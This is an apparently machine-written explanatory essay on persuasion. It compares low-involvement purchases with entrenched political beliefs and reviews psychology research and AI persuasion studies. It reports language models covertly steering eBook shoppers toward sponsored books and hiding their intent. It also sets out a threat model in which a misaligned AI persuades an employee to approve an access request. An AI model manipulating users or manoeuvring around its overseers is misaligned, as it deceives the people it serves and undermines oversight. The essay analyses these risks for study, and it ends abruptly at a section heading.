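# Why changing a low-involvement purchase decision differs from changing entrenched political beliefs

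## Two persuasion problems and the argument that links them

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, without force. It includes both the product description that gets a shopper to pick one eBook over several similar ones and the conversation, or more likely years of conversations, that gets a voter to drop a long-held view on gun control. Psychologists and marketing researchers treat these as different tasks because the voter has much more reason to resist. The difference has some practical importance because AI companies now train models to sell, and a model that gets very good at persuading shoppers may also be getting good at persuading voters. It is also unclear whether an AI with bad goals would need to persuade anyone as resistant as the voter.

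### A shopper and a voter

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) set up a fairly realistic shopping task. Frequent eBook readers browsed a catalogue of Kindle titles, using either a search page or a chatbot, and picked one book to receive. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the titles to be "sponsored" and told some of the chatbots to steer people towards them. A reader who wants a detective novel and would be content with any of six might take the one the chatbot praised most.

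Not much has changed in her mind. She has formed a belief, meaning something she takes to be true, perhaps that the plot moves quickly. She also has a mildly favourable attitude to the book (an attitude is a person's overall evaluation, for or against, of a product, policy, person or group). Her behaviour was to choose the book, and she could have done that without the belief or the attitude, by taking whatever was at the top of the screen. Either way, she still holds the convictions she had before the session. This is a low-involvement purchase, a cheap and often habitual choice among similar products, which people make with little thought because a mistake matters little. Involvement is how much a decision or issue matters to a person, whether for its consequences, for their values or for how others see them. Salvi and colleagues tested how much the chosen book was worth to people by offering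 them a dollar instead.

The voter has opposed stricter gun laws for twenty years. He believes that background checks on gun buyers do nothing to prevent shootings. If a well-informed friend convinces him over a long exchange that they do prevent some, he has changed his mind about a subject he cares about. But he may still oppose stricter laws because he thinks the government has no business keeping lists of gun owners. Even if his attitude to the laws softens too, he may vote for the same candidate as before, because he agrees with her about taxes or because his family has always voted for her party.

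His tie to the party is a loyalty, meaning a lasting attachment to a party, group, brand or person that survives particular disappointments. Shoppers have loyalties as well. A reader who has bought every novel by one author for fifteen years, including the bad ones, would be much harder for the chatbot to persuade than a reader who just wants a detective story, though the price of the book is the same. And a voter facing a list of unknown names for a county office may give the choice about as little thought as the eBook shopper does. So the two problems correspond only roughly to commerce and politics. Involvement matters more, together with attitude strength, the degree to which an attitude lasts, resists attack and guides thought and behaviour.

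Belief can change without behaviour changing, and vice versa, so measuring one does not measure the other. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines persuasion as influence aimed at a person's belief or behaviour, and its studies recorded the two separately. Participants rated their belief before and after talking with a model, then received two requests to act on their final view, one for a commitment in principle and one for money.

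Even belief ratings need some caution. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on whether persuasive AI could become a large-scale danger, distinguishes beliefs that strongly influence what people do from beliefs they profess mainly to show which group they belong to. The essay's guess is that professed beliefs are easier to change and matter less. If that is right, a voter's questionnaire answer could change more than the beliefs that guide their behavior, or stay the same despite private doubts.

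Writers also disagree about whether "persuasion" includes manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits the word to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and defines manipulation separately as working by deceit. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as the kind of persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. The wider definition is more useful for comparing the shopper with the voter, since we can't tell from a sales figure whether the buyer weighed reasons or was tricked.

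### Three units of effect

Studies of shoppers usually report changes in percentage points. If 20 of every 100 shoppers pick the sponsored book without a sales pitch and 30 pick it with one, the pitch has raised the share by 10 percentage points. That is also a 50 percent increase, which sounds much larger. Relative figures are common in advertising, where starting rates are tiny. If the share of viewers who click on an ad rises from 2 percent to 2.2 percent, that is an increase of 10 percent, or 0.2 percentage points.

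Studies of political views more often use points on a 0–100 scale. The voter might rate his agreement with "gun laws should be stricter" at 20 before a conversation and at 26 after it, a shift of 6 points. Simon illustrates a 10-point shift with someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks with the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer and still preferring white wine. Studies report averages, so a 6-point shift could mean that everybody moves by 6 points, or that one person in ten moves by 60 while the rest don't move.

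The third unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers to the gun question have a standard deviation of 30 points, a 6-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations. On a question where most people already agree and the standard deviation is 10 points, the same shift is 0.6 standard deviations. Researchers like this unit because it lets them compare studies that use different scales, but the result depends partly on how much the participants disagreed to begin with.

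The largest effect in these units isn't necessarily the strongest persuasion, because a percentage point of purchases is a count of people who crossed a threshold, while a point on an agreement scale is a distance people moved, whether or not they were near a threshold. Suppose 100 voters will each back a ballot measure if their support for it is above 50. An argument that lowers each voter's support by 10 points changes no votes if they all start at 80, but changes all 100 if they all start at 55.

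The same push can change more decisions when more people are close to indifferent. Suppose that people act once their inclination passes some threshold, and that inclinations follow a bell curve. If half were going to act anyway, a push of a quarter of a standard deviation raises the share who act to about 60 percent. If only 5 percent were going to act, the same push raises the share to about 8 percent. The effect is 10 percentage points in the first case and 3 in the second, although the persuader was equally persuasive in both. Shoppers choosing among similar eBooks are close to indifferent, so a small push can change many of their choices.

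Effects with the same label can still be in different units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a table of persuasion studies that lists a rise in how often people made errors in the same column as changes in how far people agreed with a statement. Both are labelled "pp", for percentage points, although a note says that the studies measured their effects in different ways. Comparisons make sense when they keep the outcome and the unit fixed and vary one thing, such as the persuader or the topic.

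### Tuning on conversions, and misaligned AI

A conversion is the action a seller wants and can record, such as a click, a sign-up or a purchase. Conversion optimization means repeatedly changing messages, or training the model that writes them, to raise the rate of conversions. In advertising, the term also covers changing who sees an ad without changing its wording. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, a help page for companies that advertise in ChatGPT, describes a system that does this. The advertiser chooses one event, such as a purchase, and the system predicts how likely a conversion is and bids for ad space accordingly. This can raise sales just by finding people who were about to buy, without any gain in persuasive skill.

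*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to write ads. Meta started with old ads for which advertisers had tried several texts with the same picture and audience. It paired the texts, marked the one with the higher click rate in each pair as better, and used the pairs to train a "reward model", a program that scores new ad text. The language model then wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and Meta adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring text, with penalties for drifting too far from its original behaviour and for running long.

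Clicks stood in for purchases, which advertisers ultimately want but which are so rare per viewing that they make a noisy signal. *RELATE* (2026), a similar system for writing ad text, includes the conversion rate in its reward, along with the quality and diversity of the text. Neither reward includes a measure of what the reader believes afterwards. Jiang and colleagues also tested their model on direct-response ads, which ask for an immediate action, and left out brand ads, which try to build awareness and are presumably closer to creating loyalty.

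A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a slightly broader definition, in which the relevant intentions may also be those of a community or society as a whole. It describes two ways misalignment can arise. Developers may train a model towards a measurable goal that only roughly matches what they want, or the model may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. An ad-writing model that sells what its advertiser asked it to sell is not misaligned in the narrower sense, even if shoppers object.

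Persuasive skill can therefore be dangerous in two ways, depending on whether it serves a person's goal or the AI's own. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out the capabilities at which the company considers its models a severe risk, places "harmful manipulation" under misuse, where a person uses the model to manipulate others. It covers misalignment separately, with thresholds for stealth and the automation of AI research. The argument about shoppers and voters is about misalignment, so it has to include an account of what the AI itself would be trying to get from people.

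### The argument in four steps

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, gives the usual form of that story: an AI that cannot yet do much in the world by itself could talk people into doing things for it. *Risks from AI persuasion* adds the commercial half. Companies can show two versions of an ad to random groups and see which does better, which makes training data for persuasion easy to get. Put together, the worry runs like this:

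1. An AI tuned on conversions gets better at causing purchases.
2. What it learns in the process also works on strong beliefs and loyalties.
3. A misaligned AI would need to change such beliefs and loyalties to get what it wants.
4. So commercial success measures a dangerous ability.

The first step of the argument is probably the safest, but it can still fail. A model can raise clicks without raising purchases, and a company can raise purchases through better delivery without any change in the model's writing. Inferring persuasive skill from a sales figure requires ruling out both possibilities.

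Most of the dispute is about whether skill at selling products carries over to changing political beliefs. *Risks from AI persuasion* supports the idea that it does with a guess that much of being persuasive comes down to standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a show of empathy and shared group membership, none of which is specific to a product. The same essay also gives a good reason for doubt. Our ancestors presumably had to deal with people who wanted to manipulate them, so evolution should have made us hard to talk into important changes of behaviour during short contacts with parties we don't trust. Simon likewise thinks that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

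If the skill doesn't carry over, and a misaligned AI does need converts, a model could double a bookseller's revenue without getting any better at changing the voter's mind. This weakens the conclusion without refuting it, since sales could still be a rough indicator. A more capable model might be better at both selling and political argument because it is better at most things. Sales figures would then rise along with the dangerous ability, even if nothing the model learned from selling had contributed to it.

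Rejecting the third step can strengthen the argument. Suppose a misaligned AI only needs an employee to approve a routine-looking access request. The employee, like the shopper, can act without changing any belief or loyalty. Skill at prompting small, low-thought actions is then dangerous in itself, whether or not it also works on the gun-control voter. This is possible because an action can have large consequences even when it has little effect on the person who takes it. Buying the wrong eBook barely affects the shopper and harms no one else, whereas an approval can affect the employee just as little and do a great deal of damage.

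Official definitions differ on whether changing people's actions is enough without changing their beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists persuasion among the capabilities relevant to losing control of AI and defines it as the ability to convince others to take certain actions or hold certain beliefs. A system that only prompted actions would therefore qualify. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation concerns models that substantially change "beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts. Read literally, it would exclude a system that got people to take consequential actions without changing their beliefs.

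The argument linking the two problems holds only under certain conditions. An AI that could get what it wanted by breaking into computers would need nothing from people, so we could infer little about the danger from its sales record. An action that looks minor to an outsider may also be risky for the person taking it. An administrator who could lose her job over a bad approval has good reason to think carefully, so she is more like the voter than the shopper. In either case, the AI can persuade only if its message reaches the intended person. Sellers pay for that exposure. A misaligned AI might already have it, if the administrator uses that AI as her assistant all day, or it might have no way of reaching her.

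## Involvement and the two routes to persuasion

A message's effect depends partly on elaboration, the amount of thought a person gives to its arguments. This is the main idea of the elaboration likelihood model, which the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). The model explains fairly well why someone who doesn't care which razor they use might prefer the one a tennis star recommends. It works less well for people who care a great deal, because they can care for different reasons, which affect how they respond to a good argument.

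### How the model works

Petty and Cacioppo wanted to explain why nearly every factor researchers had studied, such as the speaker's expertise, raised persuasion in some experiments, lowered it in others and made no difference in the rest. Their model attributes much of this inconsistency to differences in how hard people were thinking. A speaker's expertise should matter much more to someone who is barely following the message than to someone who is checking its reasoning.

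The model assumes that people want their attitudes to be correct but can't examine every message. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a tax reform proposed by the US Treasury Secretary. One listener might rework his own tax return under the new rules and consult a lawyer. Another might accept the plan because the Secretary presumably knows about taxes, or reject it because he opposes all tax increases. Most people fall somewhere between, and their place on this continuum depends on motivation and ability. People are more motivated to think when the topic affects them, when they are responsible for the decision, or when they enjoy thinking. They are more able to think when the message is clear, nothing distracts them and they already know something about the subject. Careful thinking requires both motivation and ability, so a listener who would lose thousands of dollars under the tax plan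 but can't follow its details may still rely on the Secretary's reputation.

Someone who is motivated and able to think about a message responds to its arguments with thoughts of their own. If these thoughts are mostly favourable, and the person remembers them, their attitude moves towards the message. If the thoughts are mostly unfavourable, it moves away, so a bad argument can do more harm with a careful audience than with a careless one. Petty and Cacioppo call attitude change through weighing arguments the central route. In the peripheral route, simple cues change the attitude, such as a famous endorser, a pleasant mood or the mere number of arguments. Cues have most influence when people lack the motivation or ability to think about the message. Without a cue, such people keep the attitude they had.

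The two routes lie on a continuum, and cues lose influence gradually as people think more. At moderate levels of thinking, a cue can help people decide whether a message deserves their attention. A person's existing attitude may also bias their thinking by influencing which thoughts come to mind.

Finally, under the model, attitudes that people change through the central route should last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than attitudes they change through the peripheral route. The proposed reason is that someone who thinks an argument through goes over the same ideas several times and connects them, which makes the new attitude easier to recall and harder to change. Petty and Cacioppo reviewed the evidence for this prediction in *Consequences of the Route to Persuasion* (1986), a later chapter of the same book. If the prediction is right, a persuader who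 relies on cues can win agreement easily, but another persuader with a better cue can probably reverse it.

### The disposable-razor experiment

The early evidence for the model came from studies of policy issues. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested it by giving students strong or weak arguments for a position they opposed. It was less clear that the results would hold for products. The worry about AI is roughly the reverse, that sales skills will carry over to politics. A first attempt with a shampoo ad only partly supported the model. Argument quality mattered more to involved readers, as predicted, but attractive endorsers influenced involved and uninvolved readers equally. The researchers concluded that readers had probably treated the endorsers' hair as evidence that the shampoo worked.

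Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, chose a product for which an endorser's fame was irrelevant. They gave 160 students at the University of Missouri a booklet of 12 magazine ads, ten of them real. The sixth ad was for Edge, a fictitious disposable razor. To raise involvement, they told half the students that they could pick a disposable razor as a gift for taking part, and that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The other students expected to pick a toothpaste and read that the company was testing Edge only on the East Coast.

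The ad came in four versions. Two had strong arguments, including a new honing method for extra sharpness, a coating that prevents nicks and rust, and a test in which Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The other two had weak arguments: the razor floats, comes in various colours, causes no more nicks than the competition, and can be used only once, but that use "will be memorable". Each set of arguments appeared once with pictures of two well-known athletes, a golfer and a tennis player, and once with pictures of average-looking people from Bakersfield, California.

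Afterwards the students rated the razor on three scales from −4 to +4. The averages were:

| Involvement and endorsers | Weak arguments | Strong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Low involvement, ordinary citizens | −0.12 | 0.96 |
| Low involvement, famous athletes | 1.21 | 1.85 |
| High involvement, ordinary citizens | −1.10 | 1.98 |
| High involvement, famous athletes | −1.36 | 1.80 |

Among the students who expected toothpaste, strong arguments raised the razor's rating by about 0.9 points, and endorsements from famous athletes raised it by about 1.1. Among those who expected a razor, strong arguments raised it by about 3.1 points, and the endorsements made no reliable difference. The second group recognized and liked the athletes at least as much as the first group did, but this didn't affect what they thought of the razor.

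Only the arguments significantly affected purchase intentions. On a four-point scale, where 4 meant they would definitely buy Edge, students averaged 2.23 after strong arguments and 1.68 after weak ones, and the gap was larger under high involvement. The athletes made uninvolved students like the razor more but did not significantly increase their intention to buy it. Attitudes also matched intentions more closely under high involvement, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.36. This fits the prediction that attitudes based on careful thought guide behaviour better, though the difference between the correlations narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference may also have arisen because the low-involvement students had read that Edge would not be on sale near them, which could by itself weaken the link between liking the razor and planning to buy it.

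Nobody bought anything in the experiment, and the students answered straight after reading the booklet, so the results can't show whether their attitudes lasted or would have affected what they bought. There is also no direct evidence that the involved students thought more. When Petty and colleagues asked what had crossed their minds during the ad, students listed about one thought each about the product, with no difference between conditions. The researchers suspected that they had asked too late, after the students had seen the other ads.

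The bigger problem for a comparison with politics is that "high involvement" here meant choosing a free disposable razor, which is still a low-involvement decision by any ordinary standard. Participants also had no existing view of Edge to defend, because the brand didn't exist. The experiment shows that even a trivial stake can make people attend to arguments, but it didn't test what happens when the stake is a conviction someone has held for twenty years.

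### Consequences, values and impressions

Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled 38 studies and concluded that researchers had been using "involvement" for three different things: involvement through consequences, through values, and through the impression people make on others.

In studies of consequences, researchers usually told students that a new policy, most often a compulsory final exam, would start next year at their own university. To make other students less involved, they said it would apply at a distant university or start in ten years. Researchers studying values mostly used issues like abortion and the Vietnam War, and sorted people by how important the issue was to them or how many positions on it they found unacceptable. Those studying impressions told people they would later have to discuss the topic in front of someone who might judge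 them.

For each kind, Johnson and Eagly calculated, in standard deviations, how much more the highly involved people were persuaded than the less involved. A negative number means that involvement made people harder to persuade.

| Reason for involvement | Studies | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Values | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
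| Impressions | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

(Two studies tested both consequences and impressions, so they count twice.)

The results in the consequences row resemble those of the razor experiment. Involvement makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive, and the two effects roughly cancel out on average. In the values row, involved people were harder to persuade even with strong arguments. Without three unusual studies, the average of −0.48 shrinks to −0.32 but stays negative.

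An older theory, from the psychologists Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif and their colleagues, gives a reason for this resistance. In this theory, a person accepts some positions on an issue, rejects others and has no firm view on the rest. Highly involved people reject more positions and are neutral about fewer. A voter who cares little about guns might consider longer waiting periods, licences or a register. A voter who has opposed stricter laws for twenty years may find all three unacceptable, so nearly any message in favour of change argues for a position he already rejects.

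The effect of impressions is smaller and rests on only five studies. Johnson and Eagly explain it by arguing that people who expect an audience whose opinions they don't know stay close to a moderate position they can defend, whether the arguments they hear are good or bad. In one of the experiments the effect disappeared when the researchers cancelled the discussion, so it may mostly reflect what people are willing to say.

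Buying a car and having a view on abortion are both "high involvement", but on these figures involvement should affect persuasion differently in the two cases. The car buyer could lose money or get stuck with an unreliable car, so she wants to know which model is better. Good evidence about repair costs should influence her more than it would influence someone who isn't buying, whereas a good argument about abortion should influence a committed person less than it would influence someone indifferent. The argument might still influence the committed person somewhat, since the figures compare two groups and don't show that either was unmoved. Real cases are also less clear-cut, because some people buy a car partly to impress the neighbours or because they object to petrol engines. Nobody in these studies was buying a car. Of the 20 studies of consequences, three used products and 16 used university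 policies.

Petty and Cacioppo don't think values need a separate category. In their 1986 book, they had already allowed that the usual effects might not appear when an issue is closely tied to someone's central values, as Johnson and Eagly acknowledge. In a 1990 reply, Petty and Cacioppo defended a single idea of personal relevance. They argued that relevance makes people think more, and that the resistance comes from biased thinking and from other differences between committed people and everyone else, such as what they already know.

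The meta-analysis gives them some support. Subtracting the weak-argument figure from the strong-argument figure shows how much more argument quality mattered to involved people than to uninvolved ones. The difference is 0.57 for consequences and 0.30 for values. So people with values at stake seem to have paid more attention to the quality of the arguments, while also leaning against the message. This calculation is rough, because the strong and weak arguments often came from different studies, and the weak arguments in the studies of values weren't very weak. Both sides still expect the committed voter to resist, but they disagree about why.

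Prior knowledge is probably the more serious complication. Participants generally knew a lot about the subject in the studies of values and little in the studies of consequences. Johnson tried to separate the effects of knowledge and involvement in a doctoral dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*. In two experiments on consequences, involvement made argument quality matter more only among people who knew little about the topic. Johnson and Eagly suspect that consequences may have this effect only when people are forming an attitude rather than changing one. If so, the car buyer fits the pattern only while she is new to the market. Someone who has driven the same make for thirty years and knows its faults may be no more open to a strong argument than the voter is.

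### How the model has held up

Johnson and Eagly also found that the results for consequences depended heavily on who had run the experiment. They compared studies by Petty, Cacioppo and others connected to Ohio State University with studies by everyone else. In the Ohio State group, involvement raised the effect of strong arguments by 0.56 standard deviations and lowered that of weak ones by 0.58, as the model predicts. In the other group, the figures were 0.14 and 0.01, neither clearly different from zero. Differences in the arguments didn't explain the gap. The Ohio State researchers may have been better at making students feel involved, or they may have left weaker results unpublished. Johnson and Eagly couldn't tell which, partly because 40 percent of the studies hadn't checked whether the attempt to raise involvement had worked.

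The evidence on cues is somewhat more reassuring. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, varied how likable a speaker was and whether the speaker gave two arguments or six. Participants who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments, not the speaker's likability. Verplanken (1991), in *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, tested the question outside the laboratory by giving adults of various ages a message about the risks of generating electricity from coal. Credible sources were more persuasive than less credible ones only among people who were unlikely to think much about the message. This result is useful support because the topic was a real public controversy and the participants weren't all undergraduates.

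The model also has a logical problem. Petty and Cacioppo define a strong argument as one that prompts mostly favourable thoughts when people think about it carefully. In a passage in *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), the communication scholar O'Keefe points out that this definition protects the prediction from failure. If careful readers aren't persuaded by the "strong" message, the researcher can conclude that its arguments weren't strong. The definition also gives little help to anyone trying to write a strong argument, because they have to test arguments to find out which ones work.

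In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) object to the idea of two routes. They argue that people use cues and arguments in the same way, as evidence. A reader can conclude that a toothpaste is good from a dentist's endorsement, if she believes that experts are usually right, or from the list of ingredients, if she believes that fluoride prevents decay. On this view, the important difference between the cue and the arguments in most experiments is that the cue was easier to process. A long and complicated account of the dentist's career should then influence involved readers more than uninvolved ones, because only the involved readers would make the effort to read it.

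Some evidence fits this account better than a simple version of the two-route model. Kruglanski and Thompson cite an experiment by Sorrentino and colleagues in which a speaker's expertise had more influence when the topic was personally relevant, at least among people who strongly prefer certainty. Petty and Cacioppo can reply that the same feature may be a cue in one setting and an argument in another, which is how they explained the effect of the shampoo endorsers' hair. This is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to test.

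Whether persuasion involves one process or two makes little difference to the comparison between shoppers and voters, because both accounts predict that people will put in more effort when they care and otherwise rely on whatever is easiest to use. Kruglanski and Thompson's single-process account gives a reason to be careful about equating cues with low involvement, since a trusted person's endorsement might be good evidence even to someone who is thinking hard.

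### Varying thought and tailoring with AI

These theories are hard to test with human persuaders, who bring tone of voice and social pressure along with their arguments, so it is difficult to say what caused any change. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to keep the arguments similar while varying how it delivered them. They ran two online experiments with American adults in May 2024, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on schools (1,819 people). The questions included spending on border security and whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom (Petrova, 2026, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*).

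The model always argued against the participant's starting position. Some participants read a single message making the strongest general case, and others read one tailored to their background and political views. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued with them directly. With a fourth group, the model conducted a "motivational interview", a technique from therapy in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. Argyle and colleagues expected the general message to do worst and the interview to do best, because tailoring should make the arguments fit better and conversation should make people think more.

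The general message did about as well as the tailored message and the debate. Most of the approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percent of the scale's length, compared with control groups. The motivational interview tended to be weakest and had no clear effect on immigration attitudes. The experiments were large enough to detect differences between approaches of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, so any advantage of tailoring or conversation in this setting was probably smaller than that. People also became slightly more willing to vote for a candidate who held the position the model had argued for.

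Immigration involves many people's values, yet a paragraph from a chatbot had a measurable effect on their attitudes. This is compatible with Johnson and Eagly's results, which suggest that such attitudes are harder to change, not that they are fixed. The change was modest, though. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person who started at 20 would end up at about 23, still firmly on the same side.

The tailoring result counts fairly strongly against the common belief that a political message works much better when it fits the individual, at least when the tailoring uses the kind of information people give in a survey. The conversation result is weaker evidence about the elaboration likelihood model, which doesn't predict that extra thought always increases persuasion. When people disagree with a message from the start, more thought could just as well produce more objections. The model more clearly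 predicts that thoughtful change lasts longer, but the experiments measured attitudes only in the same survey session. Argyle and colleagues add that six short turns may not be a good way to get people to think hard, and that longer or repeated conversations, or conversations with someone the participant knows, might work differently.

Participants also reported whether they saw people on the other side of the issue as reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, participants' opinions moved closer to their opponents', but their view of those opponents did not improve. On schools it did improve, but only after the conversations, in which the model's messages often included arguments for tolerance.

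## What persuasion achieves in a cheap purchase

Most persuasion research, including the political experiments with GPT-4, measures what people think after reading or hearing a message. But people often make cheap purchases with hardly any thought. Someone who needs detergent usually buys the same brand as last time, and getting her to buy a different one may not require changing her opinion of either.

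### Thirteen seconds at the shelf

In *An Examination of Consumer Decision Making for a Common Repeat Purchase Product* (1984), Hoyer argued that shoppers have little reason to put effort into choosing a product in the store if they buy it often and it isn't important to them. They tend to use very simple rules, such as buying the same brand every time, the cheapest one, or the first one they recognize.

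Hoyer in the United States and Leong in Singapore observed shoppers buying detergent and shampoo. *Measuring the Value of Point-of-Purchase Marketing with Commercial Eye-Tracking Data* (Chandon, Hutchinson and Young, 2001) reports that these shoppers took 13 seconds on average to decide and spent 9 of them on the product they chose, which left about 4 seconds for everything else on the shelf.

Shoppers may take in more than their quick choices suggest. Chandon and colleagues tracked the eyes of 309 American shoppers as they looked at a picture of a shelf of fruit juices or detergents and said which brands they would buy. They paid more attention to brands and prices than earlier research in stores had suggested, though knowing they would have to name brands may have made them look harder. Looking at a brand made shoppers 30 to 120 percent more likely to consider it. Being easy to see helped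 a brand most when shoppers were unlikely to think of it from memory.

Shops can therefore change what people buy by changing what they see. *Does In-Store Marketing Work?* (Chandon, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2008) reviews field experiments from the 1970s onwards in which doubling a product's shelf space raised unit sales by 28 to 45 percent on average, with no change in price or location. Smaller changes have less certain effects. Drèze, Hoch and Purk, who ran the most comprehensive set of store experiments, found almost no benefit from giving a brand more room than it already had. Shelf height mattered a lot in their experiments, and the best position was near the shopper's eyes or hands.

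Attention doesn't always lead to a purchase. In an eye-tracking experiment with soaps and pain relievers, Chandon and colleagues found that people were more likely to notice a brand, and therefore to choose it, when more of its packages were at the front of the shelf. Putting the brand on the middle shelves also made people more likely to notice it, but not to consider or choose it.

### Buying first and forming an attitude later

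The effects of television advertising are harder to explain because people see commercials away from the store. Much of the information in commercials is trivial, and viewers rarely feel that a commercial has persuaded them. Krugman (1965), in *The Impact of Television Advertising*, suggested that viewers are right about this and that commercials can sell products anyway.

Krugman, who worked in market research, thought that viewers learn from commercials without being involved enough to argue with them. Suppose a commercial presents a washing machine as modern. A viewer with no interest in washing machines doesn't object, forgets the claim, hears it again next week and remembers slightly more. After many repetitions, "modern" may be the first thing that comes to mind about the machine, where it used to be "reliable". She might still rate it as just as modern and just as reliable as before.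 When she next has to buy a washing machine, this one looks different to her in a way she couldn't explain, and she picks it. Any change in her attitude comes after the purchase.

The evidence for this was fairly indirect. Krugman found that people who watched four commercials in a row remembered the first and last ones best, which is also how people remember nonsense syllables. He took this as a sign that viewers learn advertising the way they learn unimportant material. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that purchases come before attitudes. Krugman acknowledged that hardly any research connected advertising to attitudes and attitudes to sales. He also suspected that the usual tests were misleading, because questioning someone in a room about a commercial could create involvement they wouldn't have at home.

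*Repetitive Advertising and the Consumer* (Ehrenberg, 2000) describes a similar sequence in which people become aware of a brand, may try it, and may develop a habit of buying it if they are satisfied. Ehrenberg thinks advertising is often effective but sees no evidence that it works by any strong form of persuasion. *How do consumers come to buy a new brand?* adds "nudging" to the sequence in a version of the model that Ehrenberg applies to both new and established brands.

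These accounts go further than the two-route model, in which even a famous endorser works by changing people's attitudes. Krugman thought that attitudes might not change until after people bought the product. If so, a survey taken between the commercial and the purchase could find no effect, even if the commercial later led people to buy.

Krugman also thought that the skills of advertising agencies mostly suit low-involvement subjects, and so might be of little use even in "a medium-hot presidential campaign". This is an early form of the doubt about whether an AI that sells well could change strong political beliefs. But he thought political subjects could be low-involvement too. Many people find information about the United Nations no more involving than a soap commercial, and he suggested that public campaigns on such subjects might change behaviour without first changing attitudes.

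### Steering eBook readers

The eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues tests what a persuader can do at the moment of choice. The 2,012 American participants chose from a catalogue of 5,495 titles averaging $7.40. The software randomly selected a fifth of the titles that matched each participant's request to be sponsored. The sponsored books therefore suited readers as well as the others did, on average, and readers who ignored the promotion would have picked one about 20 percent of the time.

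Salvi and colleagues compared five conditions. One used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. In the first of these, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of those three gave the chatbot no further instructions, another warned participants and added "Sponsored" labels, and the last told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

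| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, placement only | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

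Placement alone did very little, less than the shelf experiments might suggest. The search page's 22.4 percent isn't reliably different from chance, and switching from search to a neutral chatbot made no clear difference either. Readers who get through two or three novels a month may care more about which novel they get than shoppers care about detergent. They also had much longer than 13 seconds, since the median participant spent about 11 minutes on the whole study.

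Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot. All five models had similar effects. The share was about 6 points lower with the labels and the warning, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The models praised nearly every sponsored book. They also made the alternatives less appealing, by adding caveats or by describing them so flatly that readers would have no reason to want them. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Conversations in which the model did more to diminish the other books were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice, and tailoring the pitch to the reader's tastes was also associated with success. These are correlations, because the models chose which tactics to use with each reader. Still, it makes sense that diminishing the alternatives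 would work here, because the chatbot was the reader's main source of information about every book on offer, whereas a television advertiser can't control what a rival's commercial tells viewers.

When the models had to hide their intent, they used most of these tactics less, and the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7 percent. That was still about 18 percentage points higher than among people who used the search page.

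### What the readers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who had were asked to name the books they thought the system had favoured. Salvi and colleagues scored accuracy as the share of these books that were sponsored, and gave zero to anyone who had noticed nothing. The average score was 17.9 percent for persuasion, 35.1 percent for persuasion with labels and 9.5 percent for hidden persuasion.

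The scores are low mostly because of participants who noticed no bias. In the ordinary persuasion condition, 80 percent of the books named by participants who did notice bias were sponsored, so people who became suspicious could usually tell which books were being promoted.

Some reports of bias were probably general suspicion. On the search page, 11.7 percent of participants reported bias, but they identified the sponsored books only slightly more often than chance. If we treat that 11.7 percent as a baseline, hidden persuasion led about 3 more people in every 100 to report bias and about 18 more to choose a sponsored book.

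The result for labels is harder to interpret. Only 39.9 percent of people in that condition reported bias, even though the researchers had warned all of them that the chatbot would promote certain books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with how the chatbot argued. Some may also have noticed the labels, thought the recommendations were fair, and so reported no bias. The choices are better evidence that labels gave little protection, since 55.5 percent still picked a sponsored book.

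### How much the readers wanted the book

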